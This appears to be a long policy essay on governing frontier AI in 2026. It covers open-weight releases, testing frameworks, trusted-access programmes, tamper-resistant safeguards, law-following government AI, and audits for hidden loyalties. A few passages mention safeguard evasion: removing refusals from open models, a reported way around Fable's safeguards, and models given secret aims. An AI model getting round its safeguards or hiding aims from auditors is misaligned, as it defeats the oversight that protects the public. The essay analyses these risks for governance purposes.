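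Counting operations is easier than measuring danger, because a developer knows before training starts roughly how much computation it will use. But the count becomes a less reliable indicator of danger as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year, as Davidson and colleagues reported, a developer could reach the same level two years later with a ninth of the operations. The Commission would then have to rely increasingly on its power to designate models below the threshold.

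In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 calling for a framework to test frontier models before release. Officials presented the framework to companies on August 4 but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that the framework is voluntary and covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model and log who used it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) adds that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", and that a mixed group of officials, rather than one agency, would conduct the review.

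The framework leaves out both American and Chinese open models. It also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Voluntary testing was never likely to attract Chinese developers, who have little reason to seek the American government's approval. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than Chinese competition.

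Leaving open-weight models out of the White House testing framework protects the freedom to publish, but it means the government will examine only models that their developers could still withdraw, and not the ones that can't be recalled. Officials may have seen this problem, since they told companies on August 4 that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. Even a voluntary rule needs to be public for small developers to know whether it applies to them.

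Congress has considered promoting American open models rather than restricting them. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act was introduced on August 27, 2026 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152 (119th)*), and passed a House subcommittee on September 1. Its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), says it would direct the Commerce Department to identify barriers to adopting American open models and help remove them. The department would also assess models from "foreign adversaries" for censorship, security flaws and help with weapons, then publish its findings. Evans says the bill would ban nothing. Publishing information about a model's faults is among the mildest measures available, but buyers would learn more if the department examined American models for faults too.

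### The July letter and Amodei's statement

On July 24, 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Amodei's statement followed within days. The two positions are closer than they appeared in much of the argument about them.

The signatories acknowledge that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure. They want Congress and the administration to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give start-ups and researchers more computing power. They say any protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms".

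Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and writes that Anthropic has never advocated banning open weights. He wants to keep advanced chips from China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputes the signatories' confidence that wide access helps defenders. He fears that in biology an attacker could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He would settle such questions by testing each model before release.

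The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what counts as proof. If only demonstrated harm counts, nobody can restrict the first model that makes a new kind of attack possible. Accepting test results lets a government act in time, but it may also stop a model that would have harmed no one. The trial in which AI helped novices so little with laboratory work is a reason to treat written tests with caution. Demonstrated harm is the better standard for dangers that build up gradually, such as fraud. It comes too late for a pandemic, so Amodei has the better argument there, provided the tests come close to what an attacker would do.

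Dario Amodei's rejection of a ban on open weights has limits. In June 2026, he proposed letting the government block a model that did badly in third-party tests, according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Tougher AI Regulations Beyond Transparency*. If an open model failed, this would amount to a ban on publishing it. That is still very different from banning all open weights, because the developer could see the evidence, fix the model or go to court.

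Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia gains if many small developers and users buy chips, rather than a few laboratories. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* notes that Meta can give models away to undercut closed rivals because it makes its money from advertising. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* points out that publishing weights leaves cloud infrastructure under the control of the same few companies. Start-ups that want open models stand to save money. In a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator, cited by the Atlantic Council, nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products.

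Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it gains if cheaper competitors face more restrictions, whether or not that is its aim. OpenAI's position is less clear, because it accused DeepSeek of distilling its models but later joined the letter, which defends distillation as a common technique. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. If the report is accurate, it conflicts with Amodei's statement unless Anthropic was seeking something short of a ban. These interests don't make anyone's arguments wrong, but they are a good reason to want tests from people who sell neither models nor chips.

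Mandatory tests can concentrate power because much of their cost is fixed. Suppose testing a model properly costs $5 million. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025% of it, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend 25%. The start-up might give up on frontier models or sell itself to a larger company. To address this, Amodei would exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities. The exemption would help a small company with a modest model, but not one that wants to compete with the leading developers.

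A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would exempt companies by revenue instead. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the bill would require safety plans and audits only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That spares small firms, but open models bring in little revenue relative to their use. A developer with low revenue could therefore openly release a very capable model without meeting these requirements, even though an open release is the hardest kind to reverse.

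The government could avoid both problems by setting the threshold by capability and paying for the tests itself. The American testing centre, CAISI (recently renamed CAISSI), was poorly equipped to do this in late 2026. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), its annual budget was $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been told to report informally to the White House. If this centre decided which models developers could publish, a start-up would not have to pay for the tests, but it might need the president's goodwill to get approval.

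## Ways to spread access without releasing weights at once

A model that is too dangerous to publish may still be useful to millions of people who mean no harm. Its developer can share it with some of them, share it later, or limit what they can do with it. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) gave an early method for choosing among these options. They asked what people hope to gain from published weights, then looked for less risky ways to get each benefit. It also matters to liberals who can still refuse access, because a company keeps much of its power when access depends on its goodwill.

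### What can replace open weights

Open weights allow outside evaluation, but much of it can be done without them. OpenAI once offered $20,000 in credits for reports of failures in ChatGPT. It received more than 1,500 reports, though it learned little from them that its own testers hadn't already noticed. Researchers studying how a model works internally need far more access, because they have to change parts of it. Seger and colleagues suggest that a developer could let selected researchers download the weights, with a hidden fingerprint in each copy, or build a research service with deeper access than customers get.

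When a developer gives researchers access to a private model, it picks the researchers and may prefer those who are unlikely to embarrass it. Even honest academics can study only the questions that their access allows, and they may not know enough about the model to ask for the right access. Seger and colleagues propose that a body representing several interests decide who gets access and how much.

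Spreading control of a model is harder. Published weights let outsiders decide how to adapt it, but the original developer can absorb their improvements and hire the best of these outsiders. Seger and colleagues also recommend public deliberation and regulation, which could give citizens a say in what a company does but don't give a newspaper a model it can use without the company's consent. The alternatives to releasing weights therefore help much more with finding a model's faults than with limiting its owner's power.

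### Graded release

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose that developers open each model as far as tests show is safe. Most models would remain open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them its weights.

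Özcan and colleagues illustrate the present disorder with an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. They admit that those benchmarks don't measure the danger Anthropic was worried about, so the comparison doesn't prove that R1 was dangerous. But nobody outside the two companies could tell whether they had applied the same standard.

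A developer can also learn from a trial period in which people use the model only through the developer's service. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards to stop abuse, Seger and colleagues take that as a strong sign that it shouldn't publish the weights, since anyone who had them could remove those safeguards. The developer loses customers during the trial if its competitors don't wait too.

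Whoever sets the thresholds can block a release. A company that sets its own can lower them when a competitor publishes a model, or keep a profitable model closed by calling for more tests. A common standard would prevent both, but only among developers required to follow it. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe to open, which would leave most of the world without them. A fixed date for retesting would at least force the developer to justify the refusal again as defences improved.

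### Trusted access for defenders

Trusted access means that a developer lets selected people use abilities it blocks for everyone else. The largest trial so far began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that these included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

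Anthropic chose the members after working with the American government and others on the expansion. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing members whose software reaches so many people is sensible, because a repair to Linux protects people who have never heard of the programme. By the time of the expansion, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the best cyber tools. If the number were 200,000, Glasswing's 200 members would be one in a thousand of those who need them.

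Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets others apply for access at three levels. The first is for defensive work and is open to security teams, volunteers who maintain open-source software and independent researchers. Anthropic aims to answer these applications within two days. The second level covers authorised attacks on computer systems and is open only to organisations, for up to 75 users. The highest level covers tests of systems such as power grids and transfers between banks, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application for this level together with the American government.

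These reviews can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic's system blocked in the morning and approved in the afternoon. Approval mostly changes the safeguards rather than the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same model, but Fable 5.2, the version for general use, has stronger safeguards.

Applicants and users have little right of appeal. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days with better evidence. An approved user whose legitimate work is still blocked can fill in a form, according to an apparent Anthropic email posted by Fintable (2026). Both requests go to Anthropic itself, which also reserves the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies.

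OpenAI has made similar choices. It restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders in April 2026, according to AppSec Santa. In September it released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests, and kept the full abilities for the small group of testers that Axios described. A defender whom Anthropic rejects can therefore try OpenAI, but must convince another company that it is trustworthy.

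The US government can also refuse access. Its export-control order of June 2026 covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details. The company believed the government was reacting to a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. This is only Anthropic's account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Mythos 5 came back at first only for approved American organisations, so a foreign hospital that relied on such a model would need the continued consent of both Anthropic and the US government.

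Trusted access gets a strong tool to defenders quickly without giving it to every criminal. It does much less to reduce the concentration of power that worries Davidson and colleagues, who wanted journalists and legislators to have the same abilities as a company's executives. Anthropic's programme is for security work, so a reporter who wanted to investigate a government with Mythos would have trouble qualifying. Individual applicants must also show a government identity document, which would be dangerous for a dissident.

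### Release after a delay

An advantage of delaying release is that everyone still gets the model eventually. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time before equivalents of a frontier model become widely available an "adaptation buffer". She argues that society should use this time to prepare for what criminals will soon be able to do.

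She opposes trying to keep a dangerous ability scarce forever, because copying an ability gets cheaper once someone has achieved it. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She proposes instead to train the staff of power and water companies, build better defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and plan for recovery from an attack. She also supports modest delays to open releases, and better forecasts of dangerous abilities so that preparation can start earlier.

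How much defenders can finish depends on how long the buffer lasts. With AISI's lag of four to seven months, open models would match Mythos Preview, which launched in April, between August and November 2026, or later if they were slow to match that jump. Suppose a new closed model immediately finds 12,000 serious flaws, software companies repair 2,000 a month, and hospitals install each repair two months later. Suppose also that the quality of the best private model doubles every four months. The table shows the effects of different delays before an open model matches the new closed one.

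| Months until the open model | Flaws repaired | Repairs installed in hospitals | Quality of the best private model relative to the open one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2.0 times |
| 5 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 2.4 times |
| 6 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 2.8 times |
| 7 | 12,000 | 10,000 | 3.4 times |
| 8 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 4.0 times |
| 9 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 4.8 times |

With a four-month buffer, hospitals have closed a third of the security holes by the time attackers get the model. With a seven-month buffer, they have closed five-sixths. But each month of waiting widens the private model's lead by about 19% and delays every harmless use of the open one. After the eighth month, the hospitals gain nothing more from waiting, while the lead keeps growing.

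These numbers are invented, but Anthropic reported in June that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws had become harder than finding them. More money for repairs can therefore achieve as much as a longer delay. If software companies in the example repaired 4,000 flaws a month, hospitals would finish after five months instead of eight. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for work on open-source security, including repairs.

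Early admission also matters. An organisation that joined Glasswing in June had about two months less to install repairs than one that joined in April, a loss of half of a four-month buffer. But some organisations never install repairs, so withholding the weights until all of them had done so would amount to a ban on release.

The first developer decides who can prepare, but any competitor that catches up can cut that time short by publishing its model's weights. Toner concedes that this buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive together. A new technique might also suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer at all.

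### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers could release a model's weights sooner if its safeguards still worked after users had modified it. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of modified models from which users have deliberately removed the refusals, including hundreds based on OpenAI's GPT-OSS. People can also weaken safeguards by accident when they retrain a model for an innocent task, and standard tests often miss the change.

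The more durable methods try to make the dangerous ability hard to recover. Developers can leave the relevant material out of the training data, the approach Bengio and colleagues found promising. They can also use "unlearning", further training that tries to erase what a model already knows. To make a model tamper-resistant, they imitate an attacker's retraining while still building the model, and adjust the weights until the attack stops working. Another proposal, Deep-Lock, encrypts the weights so that only someone with a key can modify the model, which would return a veto to whoever issues the keys.

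All of these methods have limits. Özcan and colleagues report criticism that unlearning and tamper resistance either weaken useful abilities or fail against a determined attacker, though they think it is too early to dismiss either method. A model trained without dangerous papers can still read one that a user supplies. A defence that makes retraining ten times as expensive is far more likely to stop a student than a state, so it does little about the governments that gain most from a release.

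If developers learn to make safeguards permanent, they could also make political censorship permanent. Perplexity was able to retrain DeepSeek's R1 to discuss Tiananmen Square because R1's restrictions were easy to change. Liberals who want permanent safeguards to block virus recipes should therefore insist that developers publish what they have removed, and that outsiders test for undisclosed removals.

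### Private computation

Private computation would let people run a large model on somebody else's computer without showing its owner what they ask. In one method, the processor has an isolated area that the computer's owner can't look into. The user's device first checks a digital signature showing which software is running there, then sends an encrypted request that only this area can decrypt. Another method, homomorphic encryption, performs the calculation on data that stay encrypted, but it is still far too slow for large models.

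Gladstein's dissident could use a large model this way without giving the company a readable copy of her plans. She would have to trust the maker of the processor, and a flaw in its design could expose her. The host could still see when she connected and perhaps how she paid, and a government could order it to stop serving her.

Isolating users' requests from the host also prevents the host from noticing a crime. One compromise is to have software inside the isolated area check for dangerous requests, without any employee reading them. The user would then need to know what the software looks for and who receives its reports.

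Commercial services have taken a smaller step. Anthropic normally keeps users' requests to its Mythos models for 30 days. Its planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would leave those records on the customer's own systems and run automated monitoring there. A bank, for example, would control its records, but the computer answering its requests could still read them, and the bank would still depend on Anthropic for the model.

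### Public and shared compute

None of this gives a small organisation the hardware to train or study large models. An essay published by the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that governments should invest in public computing and open datasets. It argues that the money should come with conditions, such as open licences and public oversight, and that governments should also strengthen antitrust enforcement so that the subsidies don't simply enrich large companies.

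Konwinski wants a "research commons" in which universities, companies and public bodies would share frontier-scale hardware, staff and access to the best models. He writes that the universities that produced much of the research behind modern AI can now hardly use the systems built on it. A commons would let scientists work on such systems without joining a private laboratory. He admits that it could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes scarcity would push researchers towards methods those companies overlook.

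Sharing hardware can reduce inequality in computing power, which publishing weights does not do. In the earlier example, a newspaper had 1,000 processors and a government had 1,000,000. A public pool of 50,000 could lend the newspaper 10,000 for a month-long investigation. The government would still have far more, but the newspaper might have enough for its investigation.

But if a ministry decides who gets time on these machines, a newspaper may have to ask for help from the government it is investigating, and a legislature can end the programme by cutting its budget. A company that donates hardware can take it back. Several independent pools would reduce this danger, since an applicant refused by one could apply to another. A pool is still of little use for frontier research if no developer will supply a frontier model to run on it.

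### Sharing each generation of AI

Michael Dickens, who expects superintelligence to end liberal democracy by default, sketches a more ambitious plan in *On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties*. Everyone first gets a personal AI assistant that is capable but not superintelligent. Developers then make an improvement small enough that the new AI couldn't defeat all the existing ones combined. Everyone receives the new version before the process repeats.

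The small steps are meant to address the risk that whoever builds a superintelligence might refuse to share it. A developer that kept a slightly better model to itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it could not win. Dickens gives this "maybe a 1–10% chance" of working. He doubts it would help with his other main concern, that people could use their own AI for catastrophic attacks if attacking is easier than defending.

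How small a step has to be depends on who owns the hardware. Suppose power depends only on AI labour and a developer owns a quarter of the world's processors. Everyone else can run three times as many copies of the old model, so the new model must be less than three times as good to keep the developer from getting ahead. If the developer owned half the processors, any improvement would put it ahead. The others would also have to act together, which is hard to organise at short notice.

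The plan therefore works only if AI improves slowly everywhere, and no developer can ensure that alone. One company or country that skipped a few steps could overpower the rest. Dickens concludes that the plan needs a binding international agreement against building advanced AI except under narrow conditions, and against letting AI repeatedly improve itself. Countries would have to monitor one another's processors and would need something like a remote kill switch for data centres in case one broke the rules.

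He would prefer a treaty that pauses the development of dangerous AI, and he doesn't think sharing it gradually would be any easier. Both need countries to accept inspection and enforcement, but gradual sharing also requires them to agree on how large each improvement may be. A government could also abuse the kill switch by making a false accusation to shut down a rival's data centres, so the countries would need a trusted way to establish that a violation had happened before anyone could use the switch.

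## Rules and institutions that bind those who hold AI

Anyone who can shut down data centres has power over everyone who depends on them. People who license or audit AI models, or command robot armies, also have power over others. Publishing model weights does not remove this power, because governments and a few companies will still own most of the hardware. A liberal order therefore needs rules that bind these people, and safeguards in case enforcers are captured and serve those they should restrain.

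| Measure | Abuse it prevents | Who enforces it | What remains if the enforcer is captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI that refuses illegal orders | A ruler replaces officials who would have refused | An agency that tests systems before use | Courts can cancel what the system did |
| Several authorities over military and police AI | One commander turns the machines on opponents | Officers and judges who must each approve | Any approver whom the ruler cannot dismiss |
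| AI for courts and legislatures | The executive outpaces its overseers | The legislature, through its own budget | Courts and opposition parties that run their own models |
| Disclosure of abilities and instructions | A company hides what its AI can do or whom it serves | A regulator or attorney general | Other states, and outsiders who test the model |
| Outside audits | Someone gives a model a secret loyalty | Independent auditors | A second auditor whom somebody else appointed |
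| Protection of whistleblowers | Managers bury evidence | Courts | Journalists and legislators |
| Competition law | One supplier becomes irreplaceable | Antitrust agencies | Lawsuits by states and injured firms |
| Split control inside companies | An executive alters a model alone | The board and separate teams | Outside auditors and the company's customers |

### Government AI that refuses illegal orders

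In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in high-stakes government jobs should obey their superiors only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They call an agent without these limits an "AI henchman". Its only reason to follow the law would be to keep its superior out of trouble, whereas a human official also has to fear prison.

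In one example, a prison warden punishes a prisoner for insulting a guard by forging a doctor's note so that the pharmacy withholds the prisoner's medicine. The prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. Today the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue. The relevant American statute covers only persons, the pharmacy staff acted on a forged note, and some states are immune from such lawsuits.

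O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore let a government use an AI agent in such a role only after a test of how reliably it follows the law. They also suggest that courts could cancel orders issued by lawless AI, as they already cancel unlawful decisions by agencies. This is a useful second defence if the testers are captured, provided that officials still obey the courts. Scholars at a 2025 workshop on the idea disagreed about how well the threat of lawsuits would restrain companies, but few disputed that it would restrain government AI less than it restrains human officials (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

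AI already understands law fairly well. The proceedings report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But a system that can explain why an order is illegal might still carry it out.

Some workshop participants worried about perfect enforcement of laws. People object to it even for laws they support, such as speed limits, and rules that nobody now enforces strictly could suddenly become oppressive. This is a good objection to making every citizen's AI assistant follow every law, but a much weaker one to limits on government systems, since few liberals want officials to have more room to break the law.

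Gaps in the law are a more serious problem. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but may do damage at the speed and scale of AI. For example, the law may let a police officer read a stranger's public posts. Under the same rule, an AI system could read everyone's posts every day and compile a file on each critic of the government. Legislatures would have to close such gaps before a law-following system could respect the limits they want.

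A ruler who controls the legislature can also make persecution legal. A law-following system might then carry it out more dependably than human officials, some of whom would refuse. Law-following AI is therefore a weak defence against a party with enough votes to rewrite the constitution, though it is a strong one against a president who breaks it. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to a developer's moral rules as the main limit on AI because elected legislatures make law and courts can settle disputes about it, but they don't claim it should be the only limit.

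### Who commands military and police systems

Davidson and colleagues recommend that no one person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers or require approval from several senior officials, and judges might have a veto. These checks achieve little if the president appoints all the approvers and can dismiss them at will, so there should be at least one approver whom the president neither appoints nor can dismiss.

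Armies will object that they have no time for approvals when a missile is approaching, so the law could let one commander order defensive fire against incoming weapons but require several approvals before anyone deploys armed machines inside the country. The stricter rule would cover domestic deployment because a president planning a coup needs that far more than missile defence.

Military AI also needs a rule for crises in which two authorities both claim to be in charge. O'Keefe and colleagues relay a suggestion that it could stay out of constitutional crises and leave them to human soldiers. That would work only if the army kept enough human soldiers to affect the outcome. Otherwise the rule could help a coup, since Davidson thought that 10% of the robots might be enough to carry one out if the rest did nothing.

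The United States has about 18,000 police forces and nobody commands them all, so a president would find it hard to use them together against his opponents. But if most of them rented the same AI system, a single update could change how all of those forces chose whom to investigate. To stay independent, they would need different suppliers, or at least control over when to install an update.

### AI for courts and legislatures

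Suppose a welfare agency uses AI to make 50,000 decisions a month and 10% of the people affected appeal. The court has 20 judges who can each hear 50 appeals a month. The backlog grows by 4,000 cases every month and reaches 48,000 after a year. Everyone keeps the right to appeal, but most people wait so long that the agency's decision stands in practice.

To keep up, each judge would have to decide five times as many cases. AI that summarised files and found similar cases might make that possible, but if judges approved its drafts unread, the cases would still not get a judge's scrutiny. The court also has to control the system. If the executive supplied it, officials could see which cases worried the judges, or cut off the service. An open-weight model on the court's own machines avoids both risks, and even a year-old one could probably sort appeals.

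Legislatures need similar help to examine budgets, contracts and the government's own AI. Davidson and colleagues want governments to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and to share information about frontier models with legislators from all the major parties. Including every major party matters because a governing majority may not want to investigate its own president.

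Banning governments from using AI agents would be simpler. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on a ban, but they note that the public would miss out on better services and that foreign rivals might not adopt one. Officials may also need trustworthy AI to supervise private systems that people can no longer check unaided. A ban on a few uses, such as armed domestic policing, would avoid most of these problems.

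### Disclosure, audits and whistleblowers

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to disclose what their models can do, including models that only their own staff use. Companies would also reveal who was using large amounts of computing power and for what, and publish each model's specification, which describes how the model should behave. If a company cannot safely publish all of this information, it should still share it with several trusted groups, such as employees, legislators from different parties and independent auditors.

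A specification is only a statement of intent, so auditors have to check whether the model follows it and whether it has hidden aims. They could take a digital fingerprint of the weights immediately after training and store it in several places. If a company then showed auditors a clean model and sold the army a different one, the fingerprints wouldn't match. But a fingerprint can't show that the original model was clean. To check that, auditors also need the training data and code, and Davidson and colleagues would ideally also give them a history of every change to the code.

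An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could assign auditors instead, but a government that wanted a compromised model would then choose auditors who would approve it. A legislature could reduce both dangers by appointing a second auditor. Insurance is another option, since insurers lose money when a model causes harm, but the workshop proceedings report that it has apparently not improved security practices in the similar field of cybersecurity.

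Employees may notice problems that an auditor misses, so they need secure ways to report them and legal protection against dismissal. But if AI replaces most employees, few potential whistleblowers will remain. This is one reason Davidson and colleagues want employees to keep some influence over AI development even after AI can do their jobs.

Another proposal is "AI whistleblowing", in which a system alerts independent people when someone asks it to help with a coup. This makes sense for a model that designs weapons or trains other models. But on everyone's laptop, it would make private software report on its users, and a captured government could change what the software reported. A liberal society should therefore confine AI whistleblowing to a few dangerous workplaces.

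### Competition and split control

Competition law can prevent a government or an army from becoming dependent on one supplier, but it works slowly. The American government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. Blocking a merger is therefore probably more useful than breaking up a monopoly later. Davidson and colleagues also favour having separate firms run successive stages of the industry, because a firm that made the chips, the models and the weapons would need to convince fewer outsiders.

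Governments may themselves end competition. Some people want the United States to merge frontier development into one national project, which could improve security and reduce pressure to cut corners. Davidson and colleagues warn that nobody outside the project would have the skill to check its models, and that the whole government would depend on systems with the same flaws. They would avoid such a project unless it were necessary to reduce other dangers. If it went ahead, they would let several companies sell access to its models and have courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries help oversee it.

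A company can give different teams control of different stages of training and require several people to review every change to the code. These rules have to apply to the chief executive too, since she is the person most able to demand an exception. If she can fire every reviewer, the rules will not bind her unless a board she does not control protects the reviewers. The rules also slow down research, so companies will be tempted to drop them when a competitor gets ahead.

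Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. They argue that the safeguards would still help, because many people would seize power only if it were easy. A leader who first has to dismiss auditors, rewrite contracts and change the code-review rules also gives opponents time to organise. It is reasonable to think this would deter opportunists, but a determined president or executive might accept the delay.

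### What the law required in late 2026

Most of these measures were still proposals in late 2026. In the United States, states imposed the main binding duties on frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns in less than half an hour. If such a company published a false safety plan, it might lose more money from departing customers than from fines.

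Other states had mixed success. Connecticut enacted a broad AI law, SB 5, over industry opposition. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based mostly on notices. In Utah, Republican Representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have required safety plans and given whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill failed after the Trump administration called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

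The White House has also tried to weaken state AI laws more generally. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and withheld some broadband funds from states whose laws it considered "onerous". In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replies that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

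Congress does have that authority. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new risk disclosure, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. On November 19 one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, announced a revision that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was not yet public. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

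Fiefia, Butler and Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, debated such proposals on December 1. Fiefia called states "laboratories of democracy" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers replied that conflicting rules burden small businesses most and could make some services leave a state. This is a fair complaint about rules for every business that uses AI, but most of the duties in the Utah bill applied only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

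State rules also protect against capture of the federal regulator. If a federal law replaced all state audit rules and a president then told the regulator to ignore a friendly company, nobody else could enforce the audit requirement. Under Trahan's revision, a state with stricter rules could still enforce them. Liberals therefore have good reason to prefer a federal minimum to a federal maximum, even if it costs companies more.

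The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is not binding. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the process. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord leaves open the possibility of its promises later becoming law.

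The accord's promises of external audits and independent board committees are useful, but it names no common auditor or shared testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One company could hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both could claim to have kept their word.

### Three designs for a liberal order

In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier start from the idea that free societies exist in a narrow corridor between a despotic state and an absent one. They examine how AI could change individual officials' decisions, the structure of agencies and the ways citizens influence government. They recommend technical safeguards, institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight, and regulation that adapts as the technology changes.

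The corridor implies that a government should not automate its police before its courts, but it is a poor guide to more detailed decisions. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* rates Colombia's society in 2019 at about 6.4 and its state at about 5.7, but Colombia's legislature could not use such scores to decide whether to buy another police system.

Another design relies on many overlapping institutions instead of one regulator. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, supports private bodies that would stand between the government and the frontier companies. He opposes nearly all AI regulation but makes an exception for catastrophic misuse. He argues that lawsuits alone cannot deter such misuse because a company worth $800 billion could not pay for a $5 trillion disaster.

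Ball's greater fear is that security officials will try to monopolise AI once they understand its power. He thinks libertarians who deny the dangers only delay this, and that they should help define a limited role for the state before it takes an unlimited one. This is a strong argument for acting early, but it doesn't show that private bodies will stay independent, since companies could choose the most lenient body and a government could threaten the rest.

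Overlapping institutions restrain power only if each can stop the abuse. If a company needs approval from only one of five auditors, the weakest auditor sets the standard. Requiring approval from all five avoids this but lets one captured or overcautious auditor block a harmless product. A liberal society could require several approvals for AI that commands weapons or judges citizens, and leave ordinary models alone.

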